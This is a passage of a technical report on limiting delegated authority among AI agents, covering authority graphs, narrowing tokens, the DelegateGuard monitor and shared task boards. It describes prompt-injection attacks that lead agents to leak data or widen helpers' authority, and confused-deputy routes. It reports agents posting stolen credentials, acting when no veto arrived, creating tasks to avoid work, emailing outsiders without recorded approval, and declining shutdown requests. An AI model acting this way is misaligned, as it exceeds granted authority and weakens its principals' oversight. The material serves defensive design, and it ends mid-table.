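Suppose the coder may assign test runs to the tester, and the tester may assign code fixes to the coder. Their edges form a cycle. Passing work around the cycle can't widen anyone's authority, because intersecting with the same scopes again changes nothing. But the two agents can keep giving each other work until Mara's money runs out, so a cycle needs a limit on the number of hand-offs or on total spending.

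A cycle can also preserve authority after its source is gone. Suppose the planner's edges to the coder and the tester expire. If the software treats an agent as active whenever some edge points to it, the edges between the coder and the tester keep both active indefinitely. A search that starts from Mara avoids this because it finds no path to either of them.

A designer can forbid cycles, as the access engine behind *Overlaying Governance* does. *VERA*, by Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), instead records each repetition as a new event, so a loop between a coder and a tester becomes a sequence: the first coder run, the first tester run, the second coder run, and so on. The researchers extracted 47 workflow graphs from published applications and found cycles in 29. These graphs describe the order of steps, not grants of authority, but they suggest that a ban on cycles would rule out many existing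 designs.

### What falls when someone withdraws an edge

Suppose the planner directs the coder, and the coder, as Mara's named partner, may assign test runs to the tester. If Mara withdraws the planner's edge to the tester, the tester can no longer read the repository on her authority, because only that path covered reading, but it can still run tests for the coder. To stop the tester altogether, Mara has to withdraw both edges to the tester.

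Liu and colleagues give a general rule for this. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that some path connects to a principal in the graph G. When someone withdraws edge e, the agents that lose authority are

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "except", so these are the agents that can no longer be reached because every path to them used e. Since scopes differ, Mara has to apply the rule separately to each permission, using only the edges that include it.

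One simpler method cuts off the recipient and everything below it, which wrongly stops agents that still have authority from somebody else. Another follows the edges only within one organisation, which leaves agents elsewhere active after their authority has gone. The researchers replayed 1,960 withdrawals on workflows they had built. The first method was exactly right in 35.7% of cases and the second in 49.0%. The second also missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed an organisational boundary. The researchers' own rule was always right because it defines the right answer. They deliberately built a lot of sharing into the workflows, so these error rates don't carry over to ordinary systems.

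When several edges are withdrawn at once, the software needs to calculate their combined effect. The tester has two edges, and either one is enough to let it run tests. If the software checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph and then combines the results, it wrongly concludes that the tester can still run tests after losing both edges. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one affected agent in about 21% of the sets of withdrawals. The correct calculation takes only about 2 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents, so there is little reason to use the shortcut.

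The rule assumes that one surviving path is enough, so it is wrong for the 20 masked records. If Mara and Jon were two ordinary parents of the tester, the tester would still be reachable through Mara after Jon withdrew. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that approvals needing several parties require a different rule. For the joint root, the edge must be removed when either principal withdraws. It should also be removed when Mara cancels the repair, or the tester could still order records for a job that no longer exists. *Overlaying Governance* allows for group approval, but its check happens before an edge enters the graph, so somebody has to remove the edge if Jon later withdraws.

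Withdrawing an edge doesn't undo what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that withdrawal can block future reads of a database but can't recall information already received. It also doesn't cancel a request that another service is already carrying out. If Jon withdraws after the copy, the joint edge disappears, but the 20 records stay in the test folder until someone deletes them.

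### Whether a graph can become unsafe later

These searches examine the current graph. Before Mara adds an edge, she may also want to know whether her agents' later actions could give someone a right that nobody intended.

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied this question for computers with many users. Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own", and does the same job as an edge in the authority graph. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that didn't have it.

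They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. In the proof, the table imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each square of the tape is represented by a user in the table, "own" rights link neighbouring squares, and other rights stand for the symbols and the state of the machine. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether that will happen. They also showed that the question has no general solution even for one particular fixed set of commands.

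A particular system can still be proved safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in programming-language grammars, which no algorithm can detect in every case, although people have proved particular grammars unambiguous. They also found an algorithm that decides safety for systems in which each command performs only one operation. That limit is too restrictive for most purposes, since even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in the 1976 proof about how hard these one-operation cases are. If no command can create users or objects, the question of whether a system is safe can always be answered, but answering it may take impractically long.

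The take-grant model avoids the difficulty by fixing the rules in advance. Lipton and Snyder (1977) showed in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* that the question can then be answered quickly. Snyder (1980) describes four rules in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. A participant with a "take" right over another can copy the other's rights, and one with a "grant" right can give the other copies of its own. Any participant can also create a new participant or remove rights it has over another.

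Under these rules, an agent with only a "grant" right over another can still get rights from it if the other agent cooperates. Suppose the planner has only a "grant" right over the tester, so it can give rights to the tester but can't take any. The planner creates a helper over which it has both "take" and "grant" rights, and gives the tester a "grant" right over the helper. The tester then gives the helper the tester's own right to some file, and the planner takes that right from the helper.

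When every node is an active participant, one participant can obtain a right if another already has it and a chain of "take" or "grant" edges connects the two, whichever way the edges point. Graphs that also contain passive objects need further conditions, but checking whether a right can spread still takes time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. Snyder also worked out the minimum number of participants that must act for a right to spread, an early measure related to the groups that Chen and colleagues count.

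The test assumes that everyone cooperates. This is plausible for AI agents, since some of the July agents posted stolen credentials for any other agent to use. If Mara's agents could create helpers and exchange rights freely with them, she should assume that each connected agent can get whatever the others have.

The path rule prevents this if the software enforces it. Only principals can add authority, and an agent can pass on no more than it received. To find every agent that could ever obtain "copy database" without a new approval, Mara starts with the agents that have that authority, then follows the edges to every agent they may appoint, and so on. New helpers don't complicate this much, because they can't receive more than their creators have. The search becomes hard again if she adds rules that let agents gain new rights by combining old ones, such as "any agent that can write code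 and run tests may create an agent that can release software".

### Choosing a representation

The five recent proposals suit different jobs, and a designer can combine them.

| Proposal | What it represents | What it is most useful for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Overlaying Governance* | People, agents, sessions and resources | Checking access while agents work | Whose task prompted an action |
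| Chen and colleagues | Groups that can bring about an outcome | Comparing the real effects of settings | How likely an outcome is |
| *Authorization Architectures* | Delegations, and separately the flow of content | Following data after an agent copies it | How to limit combined effects |
| Liu and colleagues | Signed delegations between agents | Withdrawing authority across organisations | Joint approvals, and delivering the withdrawal in time |
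| Sempf | Rights to make decisions | Finding overlaps between domains | Evidence that it works in practice |

For the invoice repair, Mara needs only a list of edges like the one for the tester's request, a check that starts from the right principal, and a record of where customer data has gone. Signed delegations are worth the trouble when agents from different companies work together and no one trusts a single central record.

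### What a graph misses

The path rule works only on scopes that software can compare. Software can easily intersect {read repository, run tests} with {copy database}, but "repair the export" and "make the invoices reliable" have no obvious intersection. *Overlaying Governance* leaves each organisation to decide which scopes are narrower than others. Mara can turn her purpose into a list of actions, but the list won't capture all of it. If the tester reads the repository to look for faults in the refund module, every action is on the list, but the work is outside the repair she approved. Someone who understands the purpose has to judge such cases.

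A path also doesn't limit the total across several paths. If each of Mara's agents checks only its own spending against her $50, they can overspend together even though every path is correct. Zhou and Zhang point out that a common limit needs a shared count of what the agents have used.

Channels that nobody drew are harder to handle. A graph of what OpenAI intended in July would have shown no edges between its agents, although they could write to each other through a shared software service. Mara can look for such channels in her own graph by treating any resource that one agent can write to and another can read as a possible channel. The repository, its test folder and its error logs all meet that description. This works only if the "may use" edges record what the system really permits. If OpenAI's graph had listed the software service only as a place where agents could install software,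 the search would have missed the channel.

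## Attaching limits to each assignment

The authority graph for the invoice repair only helps software that can read it. Jon's database runs on a separate system, which receives only a message from an agent. The agent may report that Mara and Jon agreed to the copy, but it could be wrong, or an email could have misled it. Jon's system needs to check the limits on a task without relying on the sender's account of them.

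A credential, which engineers usually call a token, can carry those limits. It is a small digital record that an agent presents when it requests an action. The issuer seals it cryptographically so that the receiving system can detect any change.

### One credential before and after a hand-off

Suppose that when Mara approves the repair, her company's software issues a credential to the planner. The planner then assigns the tester to reproduce the fault and gives it a narrower credential.

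| Field | Planner's credential | Tester's credential |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Mara | Mara |
| Holder | Planner | Tester |
| Purpose | Repair export | Repair export / reproduce fault |
| Actions | Read, write, run tests | Read, run tests |
| Resources | Invoice repository | Invoice repository |
| Spending limit | $50 | $10 |
| Further hand-offs allowed | 2 | 1 |
| Expires | Friday | Wednesday |
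| Derived from | Mara's approval | Planner's credential |

When the tester tries to read a file, the repository's software checks the credential in four steps:

1. The seal is intact and comes from an issuer that the repository trusts.
2. The agent presenting the credential is the tester, which proves this with a secret key of its own.
3. Neither this credential nor the planner's has expired, and Mara has withdrawn neither.
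4. The credential lists both the action and the resource.

If the tester passes work to a helper, the software also compares the helper's new credential with the tester's. It refuses a credential that adds an action or a resource, expires later, or doesn't reduce the number of further hand-offs. The helper therefore gets zero hand-offs and can't pass the work on.

The tester can't use this credential to order a copy of the customer database, whatever reasons it gives, because the credential doesn't list that database. The copy of 20 masked records needs a separate credential that both Mara and Jon have approved.

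A limit written into the credential holds even when an agent rewords the task. If the planner's instruction "do not use customer data" becomes "customer data may need approval" two messages later, the credential still doesn't list the customer database.

### Three ways to pass authority on

The planner could share its own credential with the tester. Many credentials are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 random delegations in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions. An attacker who controlled a sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions if the agents passed on a broad bearer token, but only 1.5 on average if each hand-off narrowed the token's permissions. Both numbers follow from how the researchers set up the simulation, but they illustrate that the damage from a shared credential grows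 as the company connects more to it, while the damage from a narrowed one depends on the size of the task.

With token exchange, a server controls each hand-off. It is part of OAuth, the family of protocols behind requests such as "allow this app to read your calendar". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised it in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). An agent sends the token it received to an authorisation server and gets a new one back. The new token can name Mara as the person the work is for and the tester as the "actor", the party now doing it. If the tester's helper later exchanges that token, the helper becomes the actor and the tester moves into a nested list of earlier actors.

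Under the standard, a system that receives the token must base its decision on the main fields and the current actor, and treat the earlier actors in that list as information only. Jon's database could log that the helper's request came through the tester, but the standard doesn't let it refuse the request for that reason. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the token names no actor and the tester is indistinguishable from Mara. The standard only suggests limiting the scope and lifetime of tokens to reduce abuse, so in practice the server's own rules determine whether a new token is any narrower than the old one.

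Macaroons let a holder narrow a token without contacting a server. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built them from a function called HMAC, which computes a short tag from a message and a secret key. Nobody can compute the tag without the key, and the tag doesn't reveal the key. The repository keeps a secret key K and issues a token with an identifier and the tag t₀. Each new limit produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

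t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "read and run tests only")

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "until Wednesday")

The planner adds the first limit and sends the tester the identifier, the limit and t₁, but not t₀. The tester can add the second limit for its helper in the same way, but it can't remove the planner's limit without t₀. The repository recalculates the chain from K and accepts the token only if the last tag matches and the request satisfies every limit.

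A limit can also require proof from another service. A macaroon for the customer records could require fresh confirmation that Jon still approves, so the token would stop working soon after he withdrew his approval.

Macaroons have their own weaknesses. Only the service that holds K can check an ordinary macaroon, although Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this. The planner has to keep the original token, t₀, secret, because a tester that finds it in a shared log can ignore the narrowing. Macaroons are also bearer tokens, so if an agent posted one on a board like the one in July, any reader could use it until it expired, unless one of its limits tied it to a particular holder. Madden (2024) also objects, on practical grounds, that macaroons have no formal standard.

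| Technique | Who can narrow the authority | What the receiving system learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on the full credential | Nobody | That the credential is valid | Each recipient can do everything the sender can |
| Token exchange | An authorisation server | Whom the work is for and who is doing it now | Narrowing depends on the server's rules |
| Macaroons | Any holder, offline | Every limit that holders have added | Usually only the issuing service can check them |

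### Turning an approval into limits

All three techniques work only if somebody has already turned Mara's approval into limits that software can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this on top of OAuth. The user signs a delegation token that refers to two others, one identifying her and one identifying the agent. The delegation token can state the agent's goal and limits, when the token expires, and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it.

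"Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents" distinguishes task scoping, which specifies the work an agent may do, from resource scoping, which specifies the data and tools it may use. The paper argues that resource limits should be the main safeguard, because software can exactly enforce "read-only access to this folder" but not "draft a financial report". In the proposed design, the user describes the limits in ordinary language, a model translates them into rules, and the user corrects and approves the result.

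The same method can catch misunderstandings between agents. In one of their examples, a project agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it understands that it may read one dataset, and only the columns for the total amount and the vendor's name. The user or the project agent then approves this. In the invoice repair, Jon's operations agent would have to turn "some customer records" into a number of rows, a list of columns and a destination before it copied anything. The tester could confirm that this matched its request, but only Mara and Jon could approve anything wider.

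South and colleagues propose a design and leave tests of the translation step to future work. They acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors in a long set of rules. Users may also have to sign in separately to each service, and the company that manages the sign-ins could see which services each agent uses.

A limit can also disappear when software turns the rules into a credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that gives the agent general permission to send mail. The mail service would accept this credential and deliver anything to anyone. OAuth's standard scope field makes this easy because it holds only a list of words, such as "email profile phone address". Jon's software could put "copy-database" in that field, but "20 masked records, once" would need an additional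 field that the database can interpret.

The right limits also depend on how the agent plans to do the work. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for the same report. One processes approved records locally, and the other sends a larger dataset to an outside service. A credential limited to what the second plan needs still allows more than the task requires. Mara should therefore ask whether made-up invoices could reproduce the fault before she works out how few customer records the tester needs.

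### How well DelegateGuard enforced the limits

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of this kind in *DelegateGuard*. It uses a "reference monitor", a program outside the AI model that checks each action before it happens. Each agent's grant records the holder, purpose, types of data, operations, permitted destinations, number of further hand-offs, and whether someone has withdrawn it. Grants in the prototype have no expiry date. When an agent delegates, the monitor allows the new grant only if it adds nothing to the agent's own grant and permits fewer hand-offs. Withdrawing a grant disables every grant derived from it.

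The researchers used five office tasks, such as summarising a contract and reviewing code. In material that the agents read, they planted hostile instructions to send data elsewhere, give a helper extra authority, or continue after cancellation. The monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. As the researchers say, this mainly confirms that the monitor follows its own rules, because each attack plainly broke one.

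The tests with real models show why the rules need to be enforced outside the model. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, respectively, and the monitor blocked every attempt. Stronger models may resist better.

A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within what the grant allowed. The researchers compared DelegateGuard with four alternatives.

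| Safeguard | Attacks that leaked data, out of 26 | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Rules about where each type of data may go | 3 | 0 |
| Monitor that searches outgoing text for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list of destinations at preventing leaks. In ten other cases, an agent either acted after someone had cancelled the task or sent the wrong type of data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the fixed list blocked none. For Mara, the cancellation cases matter most, because a helper may start work hours after she has called off the repair.

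In a longer test, agents running Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. Without a safeguard, 38 of 45 attacks leaked data, compared with nine with DelegateGuard. Those nine were all of the attacks on the code-review task, the only one of the five tasks in which the agent was supposed to post its result where outsiders could read it. The overall leak rate of 20% therefore reflects the mix of tasks more than how often the monitor fails.

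The first grant also has to be right. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded. Leaving out the permission to send data stopped every attack but also every legitimate action.

### Leaks through a permitted destination

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent the code-review leaks. Suppose a monitor bases its decisions on who is acting, the purpose, the operation, the label on the data, the destination and the chain of grants, but not on the content or amount of the data. If it permits an agent to post a harmless comment in a public place, it will also permit a comment containing a secret when everything else is the same, because it has the same information in both cases. Anyone who can see the destination can then read the secret.

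The argument is almost true by definition, but it shows where further narrowing won't help. It depends on the secret and the harmless text having the same label. In the 26-attack test, agents could declare the labels themselves or omit them. If the database attached labels that agents couldn't remove, the monitor could block some of these leaks, but not when the approved work involves sending that type of data to that destination.

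In the invoice repair, the coder is allowed to send the test folder to an outside testing service. A credential that permits this can't keep customer records out of the folder. Mara has to have the files checked before the coder sends them, or remove the service from the list.

Checking content has its own drawbacks. The monitor that searched outgoing text stopped every leak, but when the researchers ran whole tasks, agents could complete only 20% of the legitimate ones. The leaks were also easy to detect because the researchers had planted a marker for the monitor to find. A secret that an agent had summarised or translated would be harder to recognise.

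### Which existing systems meet the goals

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, and ask what the surrounding system would still prevent. They set five goals but score existing systems on eight requirements that are more detailed, so the table matches each goal with the closest requirement. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are toolkits for building agents, and MCP (the Model Context Protocol) is a standard for connecting agents to tools.

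| Goal | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP | Standards that directly support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent can't exceed its delegated authority | No | Partly | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each hand-off can only narrow authority | No | No | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A stolen credential doesn't work for another program | No | Partly | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Someone can promptly withdraw a compromised agent's authority | No | Disputed | None |
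| Every privileged action traces back to a chain of delegation | No | Disputed | None |

Biscuit is a token similar to a macaroon, and SPIFFE, mutual TLS and DPoP tie a credential to the program that received it. "Disputed" means the paper gives a rating of "partial" in one table and "absent" in another. The ratings in the first row are generous, since none of the standards requires a designer to put the check outside the model.

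The ratings describe default settings. The researchers ran LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. None of the three toolkits is presented as controlling authorisation, so a developer who uses one has to add that control. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls authorisation, but anyone can check most of the ratings against public code and documents.

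The systems companies deploy may be less secure than the specifications. Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which examined 7,973 live servers. Over 40% offered tools without checking who was calling, and all 119 OAuth servers the study tested had at least one flaw.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built an authorisation broker, a small program that issues a narrower credential at each hand-off and checks every tool call. It blocked all four of their main attacks and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. They haven't connected it to any of the toolkits or tested it with a live model.

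One of the four attacks was the confused deputy. The broker can stop it only if an earlier hand-off removed the permission the attacker needs. If Jon's operations agent presents its valid database credential while working on Mara's repair, every check passes, so the system still needs the path rule to establish whose task it is.

### Work on standards

Several groups are trying to fill these gaps, but as of early October 2026 neither the IETF nor the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had finished a standard for delegation between AI agents.

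*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the proposal with the most formal backing. Engineers from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta wrote it. It describes how to apply existing standards to agents and doesn't define new protocols. An IETF working group has adopted it as a shared draft, which can still change.

Other drafts come from individuals and have no such status. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weak list of earlier actors. RFC 8693, according to Prasad and colleagues, has no common rules for preserving and checking that list over several exchanges, so the draft offers six sets of rules to choose from. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) would add the task, its limits and any requirement for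 human oversight to the token. That version expired in August. Kumar (2026) covers narrowing through token exchange but leaves out shared budgets and the language for writing rules, two of the things Mara needs most.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and invited comments until 2 April on how agents differ from other software and which standards people already use (NIST, 2026). According to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received over 600 formal responses and plans a project to demonstrate working systems.

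### Does narrowing prevent escalation?

Security engineers often say that attenuation prevents escalation, meaning that an agent can't gain authority through a hand-off. This is true if every action goes through the check and the first grant is right. Attenuation also rules out two of the ways tasks drift, because neither agreement among three agents nor a principal's silence adds authority to a credential.

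But out-of-scope escalation is a broader problem, because an agent can do a lot of unapproved work with permissions it properly holds. The tester could spend Tuesday looking for faults in the refund module, or timing the export for a sales presentation, without exceeding its credential. Limiting it to the export folder would prevent the refund work but not the timing, which uses the same files and tests as the repair.

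The purpose field doesn't solve this. DelegateGuard compares purposes as text, so "contract.summarize/format" counts as part of "contract.summarize" because it begins with the same words. The agent proposing an action also states the action's purpose, so a tester that labels its sales timings "repair export / reproduce fault" would pass. Tran-Truong and colleagues say that their monitor does not infer intent. The field is still useful in a log, where a person can compare the stated purpose with what the agent did.

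Narrowing permissions at every hand-off does limit the harm from such work. Most of the work tends to happen at the bottom of a chain, where agents then have the fewest permissions and can do the least damage.

Narrower credentials also don't stop agents from jointly overspending a shared budget. Zhou and Zhang recommend that before spending, an agent check the shared total and reserve money from it in a single step, so that two agents can't claim the same last $10. If a paid test run times out, the system should keep the money reserved until it confirms whether the run took place. Ordinary software avoids paying twice by giving a repeated request the same identifier as the original. An agent may instead respond to a timeout by splitting the job or switching to another tool, and the service then can't detect the repeat.

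Finally, a monitor controls only what passes through it. OpenAI could not have narrowed the Hugging Face credentials that its agents found online in July, because it hadn't issued them. Hugging Face could have made them useless to the agents by tying them to their owners' machines. To stop the agents from using them, OpenAI would have needed a network that blocked every connection the monitor hadn't approved. Tran-Truong and colleagues also list such a network as a condition for DelegateGuard to work.

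## Running a shared task board

A credential limits what an agent can do with a task. On a shared board, someone also has to decide which tasks to post, who takes them, and who has to agree first. Since 1980, computer scientists have had a good method for deciding who takes a task.

### The Contract Net Protocol

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, showed how a network of computers can share out work without a central dispatcher. A computer with a task needs a suitable idle computer, and an idle computer needs a suitable task. The protocol matches them with four kinds of message:

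1. *Announcement.* The computer with the task, called the manager, describes it briefly. It also states who is eligible, what a bid should include, and the deadline for bids.
2. *Bid.* An idle, eligible computer ranks the announcements it has received and bids on the one that suits it best.
3. *Award.* The manager picks a bidder, which becomes the contractor, and sends it the data it needs.
4. *Report.* The contractor returns its results, either in stages or at the end.

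In Smith's example, a network of sensors tracks vehicle traffic. The manager nodes can process data but have no sensors, so each announces a task to collect signals in its area. A sensor node waits until just before the deadline, then sends a bid to the nearest manager. The manager chooses bidders that cover its area with a good mix of sensors. One bidder offers three sensors, and the manager awards it a task that uses two of them.

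"Manager" and "contractor" are roles that apply to a particular task, so any computer can be either, or both at once. A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts. If the right computer is already known, the manager can skip the bidding and award it the task directly. That computer can refuse the task and give a reason.

The protocol determines who does a task but has no check for whether the task is legitimate. None of the four parts of an announcement identifies who approved the task. This was reasonable for a sensor network built for one purpose, but it is unsafe when agents work for different people.

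Suppose the tester announces "copy 200 customer records" and accepts bids only from agents with access to the customer database. Jon's operations agent is the only eligible bidder, so it wins the task, copies the records and reports back. Every message follows the protocol, but matching the task to an agent with the right access has let the tester use Jon's agent as a confused deputy.

### Who may post, claim and approve

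Mara could let only the planner post tasks, which would keep the board short. But the tester may be the first to see that the repair needs something new, and if it can't post that on the board, it may send a private message. She could instead let every agent post proposals, with no agent allowed to claim a proposal until it is approved. The planner can post tasks that her approval already covers, and the coder can post test runs within the limits she gave it.

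Even proposals need some restriction. *How 16 AI Agents Assign Work to Each Other* (Warhol, 2026) describes a small business whose agents could at first delegate to each other without limits. Within 48 hours they had passed work in circles, created tasks to avoid doing work themselves, and built up a queue of 47 tasks while getting nothing done. The operator then let only 8 of the 16 agents delegate. Warhol is one of the agents, and the operator did not review the article before publication, so the article is weak evidence about how well the fixes worked.

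An agent should be able to claim a task only if it is authorized to do the work. Ability isn't enough, as the operations agent's bid shows. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a looser rule, in which an agent that finishes a task takes the next available one. That rule works well when all the agents serve one user and have the same permissions.

A task should be approved only by a person or by software that applies a rule a person wrote, such as "test runs under $1 need no further approval". The approval has to arrive through a channel that agents can't write to. Otherwise an agent that misreads a message can post "Mara approved this" and the board will treat the task as approved. Claude Code, for example, shows permission requests in the user's own session, labels messages from other agents as not coming from the user, and doesn't let any agent consent on the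 user's behalf.

The people and agents should know these rules before work starts. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* reports that people and agents at the company agree on a set of tasks and who does each one. People set the goals and review the output.

### What a task record should contain

The table shows a record for the tester's part of the repair.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
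|---|---|---|
| Approving principal | Mara, Monday 10:14, "repair the failing invoice export" | Shows whose authority the task uses, in her own words |
| Parent task | Repair export | Connects the task to that approval |
| Scope | Read the repository and run tests; no customer data | Lets software compare the task with its parent |
| Budget | $10, reserved from Mara's $50 | Stops agents from spending the same money twice |
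| Expiry | Wednesday | Stops an agent from starting old work |
| Accountable person | Priya, on call this week | Gives people someone to ask when Mara is away |

Several of these entries also appear in the tester's credential. If the two don't match, the credential determines what the tester can do, and someone should find out why they differ.

The accountable person may be the principal, but a separate field is useful. Mara, the principal, may approve a repair on Monday and be on a plane on Tuesday when the tester starts behaving oddly. Priya, listed as the accountable person, can answer questions and stop the work, but she can't widen what Mara approved unless Mara has given her that right.

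The approval ends on the expiry date. In a contract net announcement, by contrast, the expiration time is only a deadline for bids, so a contractor could win a task on time and finish it long after anyone wanted it done.

A task's parent is also different from its dependencies. In the system that Warhol describes, each task lists the tasks that must finish before it can start. These lists put the work in order but don't show where a task came from. A task with no dependencies could come from the operator's instructions or from another agent's passing idea.

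The board's software should fill in each task's approver, parent task and budget, and let the agent write only the description and propose a scope. The approver's exact words should stay in the record of every subtask, because agents can easily lose a limit when they summarise it.

### Limits on depth and number

AgentEnsemble, a toolkit for building teams of agents, limits delegation to three levels by default, according to its *Delegation* documentation. In the earlier example of 120 assignments over four levels, a limit of three would leave 39 assignments and reduce the expected number outside the approved scope from about 8.3 to 2.0. The actual gain would be smaller, because third-level agents would have to do the remaining work themselves and could drift while doing it.

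A depth limit also does little about agents that delegate widely. If each agent gave out ten tasks instead of three, three levels would allow 1,110 tasks. AgentEnsemble can cap the total number of delegations or the number sent to one agent, but these caps are described only for teams with a manager. The total has no cap unless the developer sets one.

Limiting the queue is weaker still. Warhol's operator allows five tasks to wait and five to run, but agents can add another whenever a waiting task starts. The system also starts tasks at least 90 seconds apart, which still allows 40 an hour, or 960 a day.

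Mara can base the total on how many tasks a person could read. Twenty tasks at two minutes each take 40 minutes to read, which is plenty for a small repair. She can set the depth to the two further hand-offs that the planner's credential already allows.

She also has to decide what happens at the limit. AgentEnsemble returns an error with the instruction "complete this task yourself without further delegation". This is fine if the agent was delegating for convenience, but an agent that lacks the skill or permission to do the work should hand the task back to the planner or a person. Mara should decide whether to raise the limit, because a job that needs far more tasks than she expected may no longer be the job she approved.

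### What counts as a change of scope

The board should hold a new task for approval if, compared with its parent, the task:

- adds an action, tool or resource
- sends anything to a new recipient
- needs more money or time than the parent has left
- uses data or systems that belong to another principal.

Software can check all of these if the scope is a list. The same checks should apply when an agent edits a task. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for a harmless task and then rewrite it. An approval should therefore cover one fixed version of the record.

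An example from Warhol shows why recipients belong on the list. One agent researched the certification requirements for a medical records system, another used the research to draft a compliance brief, and a third emailed the brief to contacts at hospitals. The software started each task automatically when the one before it finished. Warhol presents it as a success that no human routed the work, and doesn't mention anyone approving the email. The operator may well have wanted it sent, but unlike research and drafting, which can stay inside a business, an email to a hospital reaches people outside it.

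The board also needs a rule for tasks that are missing limits. AgentEnsemble lets developers add checks that allow, reject or modify a delegation before the recipient starts. One sample check rejects a task that has no project key, while another fills in a missing region with a default. Defaults are fine for settings like region, but not for limits on authority. If nobody has stated who may receive the data, the board should hold the task until somebody does.

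If no computer is eligible for a contract net task, Smith suggests that the manager may loosen the requirements. That makes sense when the task requires a certain sensor, but a requirement such as "no access to customer data" is a safeguard, and only the person who set it should loosen it.

### Why a missing veto is not an approval

Some of the July agents went ahead with a proposal if no other agent vetoed it. On a designed board, this rule would let most bad proposals through even if the person in charge opposed all of them. Suppose Mara checks the board every two hours, and agents give her ten minutes to object. A proposal posted at a random time has a one in 12 chance of still being open when she looks, so on average 11 out of 12 go ahead before she sees them.

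In the contract net, a manager that received no bids couldn't tell whether the other computers were busy, ineligible or uninterested. Smith added a reply for each case so that the manager could choose what to do next. An approver's silence is at least as hard to interpret, and acting on a wrong guess can do more harm.

An unanswered proposal should therefore expire without approval. This will delay some useful work, especially overnight. Mara can reduce the delay by approving routine kinds of task in advance, naming a deputy, and letting agents do other approved work while they wait.

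Automatic approval of a plan gives no more assurance than no response at all. When an agent in a Claude Code team finishes a plan that needs approval, the software approves it as soon as the request arrives, without review by the lead agent. The agent's edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, but someone who later finds the approved plan in the log could easily think that a person, or at least another agent, had read it.

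### Who can stop everything

Mara and Priya should each be able to stop all work on the repair, and Jon should be able to stop anything that uses his database. None of them should have to convince anyone first that something is wrong. Agents can have a more limited right to pause their own tasks and anything below them. An agent that pauses too readily wastes time, but Mara can fix that later. Only a person should restart work that a person has stopped.

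In the contract net, a manager can end a contract with a termination message, and the contractor then ends all its outstanding subcontracts. Each agent has to pass the order on, so it may not reach the agents at the bottom if one in the middle has crashed. A board that links each task to its parent can find every task below the one Mara stops and directly contact the agents working on them.

Stopping an agent shouldn't depend on its agreement. When the lead of a Claude Code team asks an agent to shut down, the agent may refuse and explain why. If it agrees, it finishes its current step first, which can take a while. The user can also stop an agent directly, and that is the control to rely on in an emergency.

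In a full stop, the software closes the board to new posts and claims, cancels the agents' credentials, and then ends the programs that run them. If it ended the programs first, an agent it had missed could claim the abandoned tasks and carry on.

Priority rules and timeouts serve different purposes. Warhol's system puts the operator's messages ahead of agents' tasks and, if it needs the space, returns the oldest running task to the queue to run again later. The system also has a 30-minute time limit, but when a run reaches it, the published code only marks the agent as free. If nothing else ends the old run, the agent could start a new task while still working on the previous one.

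### What four systems record

The documentation of four working systems shows how much of an approval trail a designer gets without extra work.

| System | What it records about the sender | Approving principal on the task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
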